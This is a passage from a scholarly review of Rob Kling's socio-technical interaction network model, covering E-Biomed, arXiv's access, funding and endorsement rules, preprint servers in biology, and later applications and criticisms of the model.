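| Society officials | 9 | perhaps 1 | 8 or 9 |
| Commercial publishers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All respondents | 224 | 125 | 60 |

Although supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, the NIH replaced the plan on 30 August with PubMed Central, which would take articles from publishers and societies but not directly from authors. Publishers could wait up to a year before releasing an article. In October the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* agreed to take part on condition that the archive exclude anything without formal peer review, which ended the remaining hope that it might grow into another arXiv.

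Kling and his co-authors gave several reasons why nine society officials outweighed more than a hundred supporters. Most of the societies belonged to a federation representing more than 66,000 scientists, and their officials wrote on behalf of all their members. The officials also met Varmus in person, which ordinary scientists could not do. The federation lobbied Congress over the NIH's budget, and the American Physiological Society reminded Varmus that revenue from its publications helped pay for such lobbying.

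The most convincing reason is that the NIH needed the journals. It needed their permission to post articles whose copyright they held, their editorial boards to do the reviewing, and their agreement to drop rules against publishing papers that had already appeared as preprints. Anyone could have identified these resource dependencies before May 1999. Yet the proposal's governing board was to include "all of the parties concerned", which it listed as readers and authors, editors, computer scientists and funding agencies. The list left out both the societies and the commercial publishers.

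In the later journal version, *The real stakes of virtual publishing*, Kling, Spector and Fortuna (2004) attributed the change to the societies' public statements, whereas the 2001 draft had also credited publishers. In both versions, they inferred influence largely from the match between the new design and what these groups had asked for. NIH officials may have made part of the change simply because they found respondents' objections persuasive. Many respondents feared that patients or doctors would act on unreliable findings because they had appeared on a government website, and at least half of the most common objections concerned peer review. Such concerns would explain why officials dropped the preprint section, but not why they let publishers hold back articles that reviewers had already approved.

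E-Biomed is stronger evidence than the four cases in the 2003 article. Nobody had built the archive yet, so its software's performance could not have determined the outcome, and most of the people who determined it were not the archive's intended users.

### Whether arXiv let more people in

Advocates of online forums also expected them to help scientists at less research-intensive universities, who could now read and post papers on the same terms as everyone else. Meyer and Kling (2002), in *Leveling the playing field, or expanding the bleachers?*, examined this claim by coding a random sample of manuscripts posted to arXiv in 1993 and 1999. They found no evidence that arXiv had levelled the playing field in theoretical high-energy physics, astrophysics or mathematics.

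They explained the result with a STIN in which arXiv is one of many resources that research requires. A physicist at a teaching college may be able to read a new paper as early as anyone at Princeton but have no graduate students and little time to follow it up. As their title suggests, arXiv may have enlarged the audience more than the number of players. The comparison cannot show what would have happened without arXiv. If research was becoming more concentrated at rich universities during the 1990s, arXiv could have slowed this without any visible levelling.

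New authors on arXiv have long needed an endorsement, but in most fields they used to get one automatically if they had an institutional email address. After a surge of low-quality submissions, arXiv began to require that these authors also have an earlier paper in the same subject area. Those without one must now find an established author to endorse them personally. The rule took effect in mathematics in December 2025 and in all other fields in January 2026.

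In *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, Wang (2026) counted first-time submitters in 143 subject categories before and after the change, and estimated that the change reduced their number by about 13 per cent. Physics was largely unaffected, but in fields where researchers have few co-authors, such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half of the expected newcomers did not appear. Wang argues that this is because a new physicist usually works with someone who can endorse them, while a new economist may have to ask a stranger.

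This is a good example of a rule that is worded the same everywhere but has different effects in different networks. It also helps illustrate the step on excluded actors. But Wang's data end in April 2026, only 12 weeks after the general change, and a comparison with bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, suggested that researchers were posting elsewhere rather than doing less research. An economist or biologist with another place to post may not think an endorsement is worth the trouble. First-time submitters are also a different group from the scientists at less research-intensive universities whom Meyer and Kling had in mind.

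### Money and biology after 2003

arXiv's later finances support the model's emphasis on funding. Ginsparg took the server to Cornell University in 2001 because, according to the science outlet FirstPrinciples, it "needed a suitable institutional home". By March 2026 it was receiving over 30,000 submissions a month, about ten times as many as in 2001. Physics Today reported that it spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell's technology campus had been covering the deficits, but the university was facing cuts in federal funding and could not go on doing so.

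Cornell's name had also become an obstacle to fundraising. Greg Morrisett, the dean responsible for arXiv, said that some organisations in Europe and Asia were reluctant to send Cornell a cheque and hope that the money reached arXiv. In July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit. In September Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's blog that Simons Foundation International, XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment had committed $17.2 million over three to five years. At the 2025 rate of spending, that would cover about 85 per cent of costs over three years or about half over five. These changes had little to do with how well the website worked, so an analyst who looked only at its features would have missed them.

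Still, the donors came forward because scientists rely on arXiv, and they rely on it partly for the reasons the Standard Model gives. arXiv has stayed free for 35 years and spread from physics to mathematics, computer science, economics and other fields, much as its advocates expected.

Kling and McKim's predictions held up less well in biology. They expected few biological specialties to adopt arXiv's model, and thought that the divide between fields that share unrefereed papers freely and fields that do not would change slowly, if at all. But bioRxiv opened in 2013, well within their 20-year timeframe, and a companion server for medicine, medRxiv, followed in 2019. Both began at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and are now among the leading preprint servers. Science (2026) reported that in 2025 they moved to a new nonprofit, openRxiv, for reasons similar to arXiv's.

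Ginsparg was more accurate about biologists' willingness to post, but they did not get the single archive without access restrictions that he had predicted. Even in physics, journals lasted longer than he expected. In *It was twenty years ago today* (2011), he wrote that in the mid-1990s he would not have foreseen preprint servers and journals "happily coexisting" in different roles.

The biology servers also required less of the journals than E-Biomed would have. A preprint server needs journals to accept papers that have already appeared online, but it doesn't need them to hand over their published articles or share their reviewing. Biologists therefore got the part of Varmus's plan that threatened the societies' income least. That outcome fits Kling's account of why E-Biomed failed better than the forecast that biologists would keep avoiding preprints.

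## How later researchers used, changed and criticised the model

Researchers who applied the model outside scholarly publishing usually changed it to fit their cases. Some combined it with another theory, and others added levels of power or showed the diagrams to the people they depicted. Their work also raised the question of what kind of thing a STIN is.

### Companies, programmers, police and trade unionists

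Meyer describes several early uses of the model. In one, from 2002, Kristin Eschenfelder and Lynn Chase looked back at the web systems of four large American manufacturers and found that seemingly peripheral people, such as professional peer groups and the staff who filled orders, had been important to the systems' success. Each group lobbied for the configuration that suited it, and some did better than others.

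Walt Scacchi, Kling's co-author on the web model, applied the STIN to free and open-source software in 2005. Its developers are only loosely connected, so he argued that their social ties often explain as much as the code does about whether a project holds together. He described several overlapping networks through which people joined projects, built communities, coordinated work and developed related systems.

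Sasha Barab and colleagues (2004) studied an online forum for mathematics and science teachers. They combined the STIN model with activity theory, an approach used in education research to analyse how people pursue goals with the help of tools and a community. They thought the combination gave a richer view of the forum than either approach alone.

Sawyer and Tyworth (2006), in *Social Informatics*, compared the STIN with a model that Kling had developed with Roberta Lamb. That model replaced the "user" with a "social actor", a person whose affiliations, surroundings and identity both limit and support what they do with a computer. Sawyer and Tyworth's test case was a system that law enforcement agencies around San Diego used to share records. Patrol officers in one agency rarely used it, while agents in a federal agency used it extensively.

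Sawyer and Tyworth concluded that the STIN model draws attention to the institutions and history around a technology. In San Diego, that history included a costly failed upgrade a decade earlier, which still led managers to prefer small projects with a demonstrable return. The social actor model is better at describing what people do within such constraints. For example, federal agents discovered that their handheld devices could take photographs and record sound, and began using them in investigations. Neither model represented the particular features of a technology well. This was a gap in this case, since patrol officers avoided the system partly because they had trouble getting access to it and its functions did not suit patrol work.

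Creanor and Walker (2010) used the STIN model in *Interpreting Complexity* to study courses in which trade unionists from several European countries worked together, partly online. The conferencing software did not use standard internet protocols, so some organisations' firewalls blocked it, and learners had to persuade local technical staff to let it through. Learners who connected from home, often because no organisation supported them, generally had less trouble.

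On one course, a tutor's travel problems prevented a training session from taking place. Learners who already knew the software used it as planned. The others collaborated by ordinary email, where neither the tutors nor the first group could see their work. All the learners still achieved the planned learning outcomes. An evaluation that measured only outcomes would have missed how differently the two groups worked, but a tutor could have found this out without a STIN by asking the learners.

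### Driver licensing in a remote community

Letch and Carroll applied the model to a system in which some people had far more power than others. Western Australia's Department for Planning and Infrastructure had set up a project to find out what prevented Indigenous people in remote places from getting driving licences. The project concentrated on one community, Ngaan, where most surrounding roads were gravel and few cars were roadworthy. People often rode in open load spaces, and crashes were common and sometimes killed several people. One interviewee estimated that about 16 of the community's 1,600 members held a licence, which is a very low proportion even though the 1,600 presumably include children.

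The department ran licensing through TRELIS, a database that took ten years to develop and contained thousands of rules about drivers and vehicles. A newer policy, meant to reduce deaths and injuries among novice drivers, added computer-based tests of road rules and hazard perception. Applicants first had to prove their identity, which was difficult for the many people in the community who had no birth records. Those who obtained a licence faced a punitive probationary period and could lose it for traffic offences or unpaid fines. Those who drove without one risked being caught by the police, and many people from Ngaan went to prison over unpaid fines and road offences.

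The department was responsible for licensing policy and legislation, but its licensing system dealt only with granting and renewing licences, and other agencies enforced the penalties. Each agency could do its own job properly and still contribute to someone's imprisonment for a fairly minor offence. Most attempts to help involved one agency working briefly on one problem.

When Letch and Carroll listed the interactors, they decided that a single network could not represent the situation, so they drew a series of connected networks and arranged them by how closely the participants dealt with the community. The grassroots network, at the bottom, included the community police, the sheriff and the shire administrator. Participants with less contact with residents, such as government agencies, could make policy or provide resources. The people who best understood the community's needs therefore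 had little power to change the system.

The diagram left out the residents. They dealt with licensing only through intermediaries, and Letch and Carroll wrote that "the system is applied to them". The step on excluded actors helped bring this out, but the people drawing the diagram also chose to omit the residents. Residents who drive without a licence affect what the police and the sheriff do, so the diagram could have included them as interactors with very little power. Leaving them out draws attention to their exclusion only for readers who already know about it.

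Letch and Carroll had hoped the method would help them anticipate unintended harm. They found it useful for tracing past harm, but wrote that it still "encouraged us to look backward". Their case was a poor test of foresight, because the department was unlikely to rewrite the database or the policy. More generally, they criticised the method for not explaining how to bring about a change once an analyst has identified one. They suggested combining it with constructive technology assessment, in which experts develop a technology with a range of the people it affects. They also argued that no improvement at Ngaan would last unless Ngaan's people helped to lead it.

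### Using the model for design

Around 2010, Kevin Crowston used the STIN model in *Designing scholarly communications* to suggest what a small learned society should do next. The society, Working Group 8.2 of the International Federation for Information Processing, had about 250 members, mostly academics who studied information technology in organisations. Crowston identified six groups of participants: authors, their employers, editors and reviewers, publishers, libraries and readers. He then traced the papers, payments, reviews and salaries that passed among them.

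He also added a list of the functions that scholarly communication should perform, which the eight steps do not include. These functions included archiving findings, checking their quality, giving authors feedback and keeping the research community together. When he compared them with people's incentives, he found conflicts. For example, a highly selective conference helps to guarantee quality, but many universities pay for travel only when a conference has accepted the author's paper. Rejected authors therefore stay at home, and after several rejections they may look for a more welcoming community.

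Crowston recommended that an open-access journal handle quality and wide distribution, while conferences concentrate on feedback and on helping newcomers meet people. The group could then stop publishing conference proceedings, which added about $100 to the registration fee and three months to the production of papers. He also warned against assuming that a website could simply replace a newsletter. A regular newsletter prompts members to write for it and, when it arrives, to read it, whereas they can put off visiting a website indefinitely.

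These suggestions are practical and depend on knowing who pays for what. But Crowston left the group to implement and evaluate them as long-term projects, so the paper offers no evidence that a design based on a STIN works better than one experienced members might have chosen anyway.

### Showing people the diagrams

*Investigating the online and offline contexts of day-to-day democracy as participation spaces* (Taylor-Smith and Smith, 2018) contains the largest set of models among these studies. Taylor-Smith and Smith followed three local groups in Scotland: campaigners against spending cuts, a village improvement trust, and parents opposing a plan to turn a building beside their children's school into studio flats. They modelled 19 of the places where these groups met or communicated, including Facebook groups, email lists, a community-centre meeting room and a school playground.

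They adapted the method by including devices and regulations among the interactors, whereas Kling's group had been cautious about treating things as actors. They also interpreted architectural choice points as decisions already made, and drew timelines of how some of the spaces had developed. Their last step was to describe viable configurations and the trade-offs between them, while the last step in Meyer's list is to relate choice points to the network's characteristics. Both versions cite the same page of the 2003 article.

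Their most useful change was to take the diagrams back to the groups. At each workshop they presented two diagrams as large posters, and participants discussed them, wrote on them and pointed out some omissions. This let the people being studied correct the analyst. It could not do much for anyone the groups had excluded, because they were unlikely to be at the workshop.

Taylor-Smith and Smith asked the same questions about a room and a Facebook group so that they could compare them directly. People were more willing to contribute when they could tell who else was present, either in a room or from the visible member list of a closed group. Cost and ownership also mattered. The city's planning website was open to everyone, but developers and council staff used it in paid working hours, while the parents had to learn the planning process in their own time.

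Taylor-Smith and Smith's earlier paper, *Non-public eParticipation in Social Media Spaces* (2016), describes what the parents did out of public view. They used a closed Facebook group to teach one another how to write valid objections and to share photographs. One photograph showed three girls playing in front of the building, and someone had edited a shirtless man, smoking, into the window behind them. The parents used it in their presentation to the planning committee, which rejected the application. A study of public posts would have missed most of this preparation. However, the researcher could not join the group and had to model it from interviews and documents.

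### How widely researchers adopted it

Meyer reported that by the end of 2005 only 10 published articles had cited the 2003 article, and that mainly Kling's close colleagues and former students had used the approach. He said that actor-network theory had also started slowly. Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) received 38 citations in its first two years, still a much faster start than the STIN article's 10 in three years, and had more than 2,000 by the end of 2005.

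Researchers outside Kling's circle later used the STIN model, including Letch and Carroll in Australia and several researchers in Britain. Meyer, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *The social informatics of knowledge*, also mention studies of library collections and of how historians create geographical knowledge. This partly answers the complaint about who used the model. But the later studies built little on one another. Taylor-Smith and Smith, for example, dealt with power by asking who owned each space and did not use Letch and Carroll's levels. The model had a stronger reputation within social informatics than its use would suggest. Horton, Davenport and Wood-Harper, in *Exploring sociotechnical interaction with Rob Kling*, counted it among Kling's five "big" ideas.

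### Theory, method or strategy

Meyer thought the model was too vague to attract graduate students, who could choose more concrete approaches. Researchers also disagreed about what to call it. Kling and his co-authors called it a methodology, Eschenfelder and Chase called it a framework and a heuristic tool, and Scacchi called it a framework for studying STINs that already existed.

Meyer proposed calling the model the "STIN strategy". Its goal is a fuller explanation of how the social and the technical are related, and it influences which problems researchers choose and how they analyse them. He did not consider it a theory. Nor did he consider it a proper methodology, because researchers could gather evidence in any way that suited the case. This description fits the published studies well, which used different combinations of interviews, observation, documents and computer logs.

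Several people had privately asked Meyer whether anyone could show that a system containing both people and technology was *not* a STIN, and the new name did not settle this objection. If nobody could, calling a system a STIN would not distinguish it from any other such system. Sawyer and Tyworth, for example, reported that the San Diego system was "very much a socio-technical network", but did not say what they would have expected to find if it had not been one.

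Meyer considered this unresolved. He suggested that researchers look for where the approach stops being useful, and ask what it offers within those limits that better-known approaches do not. These are sensible tests for a strategy, which can be judged by its usefulness but not by its truth. Applying them would require someone to analyse the same case in more than one way. Sawyer and Tyworth came closest to doing this, but the second model they used was also partly Kling's and shared many of the STIN model's assumptions.

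Meyer also reported an informal criticism that the approach is biased towards organisations and has difficulty with the wider effects of technology. The driver-licensing study partly supports this criticism, because its diagram showed many public servants but no residents. Meyer's concern about the investigator's skill also remains. Workshops like those in Scotland can catch some mistakes, but they don't help an investigator who cannot get access.

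### Are STINs things or models?

Scacchi wrote as though STINs exist in the world and researchers uncover them, whereas Kling's group constructed simplified models of forums. Meyer noticed the difference and asked which view was right. K. H. Joung and Howard Rosenbaum, who studied the Library of Congress's digital American Memory Project in 2004, argued that one could distinguish successful STINs from unsuccessful ones. This distinction makes sense if a STIN is an actual network of people and equipment, which can succeed or fail at keeping a digital library in use, but not if it is a model, because a model of a failed library can still be accurate.

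Walker and Creanor (2012), in *Towards an ontology of networked learning*, offered a way to answer Meyer's question, although they did not cite him. They thought the STIN lacked a wider theory of how society works, and proposed to supply one from critical realism, a philosophy which holds that the world exists independently of what anyone believes about it. Their argument has five main premises:

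1. **Anything that has an effect in the world is real.** People's knowledge of it is always indirect and may be wrong. Walker and Creanor took this from Steve Fleetwood's work on organisations.
2. **Things can be real in different ways.** The moon is materially real, a belief is "ideally" real because it influences what people do, and social class is socially real even where nobody recognises it. A computer combines all three. Walker and Creanor added a further category for things such as data structures, which make some actions easier and others harder whichever machine they run on.
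3. **Social structures consist of related positions.** The position of conference chair exists before a particular person takes it and usually continues after that person leaves. Whoever holds it may carry on as before or change what the position involves.
4. **Technical objects are social in two ways.** Clive Lawson, the philosopher they followed here, argued that these objects carry their designers' intentions and also fit into relations between positions. Software for online tutorials, for example, may let a tutor decide who can speak, as in a traditional classroom.
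5. **A whole can have properties that its parts lack.** Nobody could explain how a university behaves just by describing what its lecturers, cleaners and accountants each do.

If these premises hold, a STIN can be a real network of positions and objects, and a STIN model is a fallible account of it. Two analysts could therefore draw different diagrams of the same network, each leaving out different parts. The argument also supports Kling's disagreement with Latour, because people and equipment both have effects but need not act in the same way.

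The fifth premise is important because showing that the parts are real does not show that the network is a further real thing. The licensing study gives a plausible example of an effect of the whole network. No single agency's rules explain why so many people from Ngaan went to prison, but the combination of identity checks, licence suspensions, fines and policing helps to explain it. The training session missed by the trade unionists is a weaker example, because one absent tutor and some unfamiliar software are enough to explain what happened.

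Walker and Creanor showed that the STIN model is compatible with realism, but not that it requires realism. Letch and Carroll had placed the model in the social constructivist tradition, which emphasises how people jointly create the meaning and form of technology, and they considered its borrowed concepts consistent for that reason. Researchers can evidently follow the model's eight steps while holding either view.

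The realist account is less satisfactory in explaining what is not a STIN. In a footnote, Walker and Creanor say that Kling and colleagues intended the concept only for digital technologies that are highly intertwined with social life. That would exclude some systems, though it doesn't specify how intertwined a technology must be. But Lawson's theory, on which Walker and Creanor rely, applies to technical objects in general, so if it justifies treating a tutorial system as part of a socio-technical network, it also justifies treating a hammer that way.
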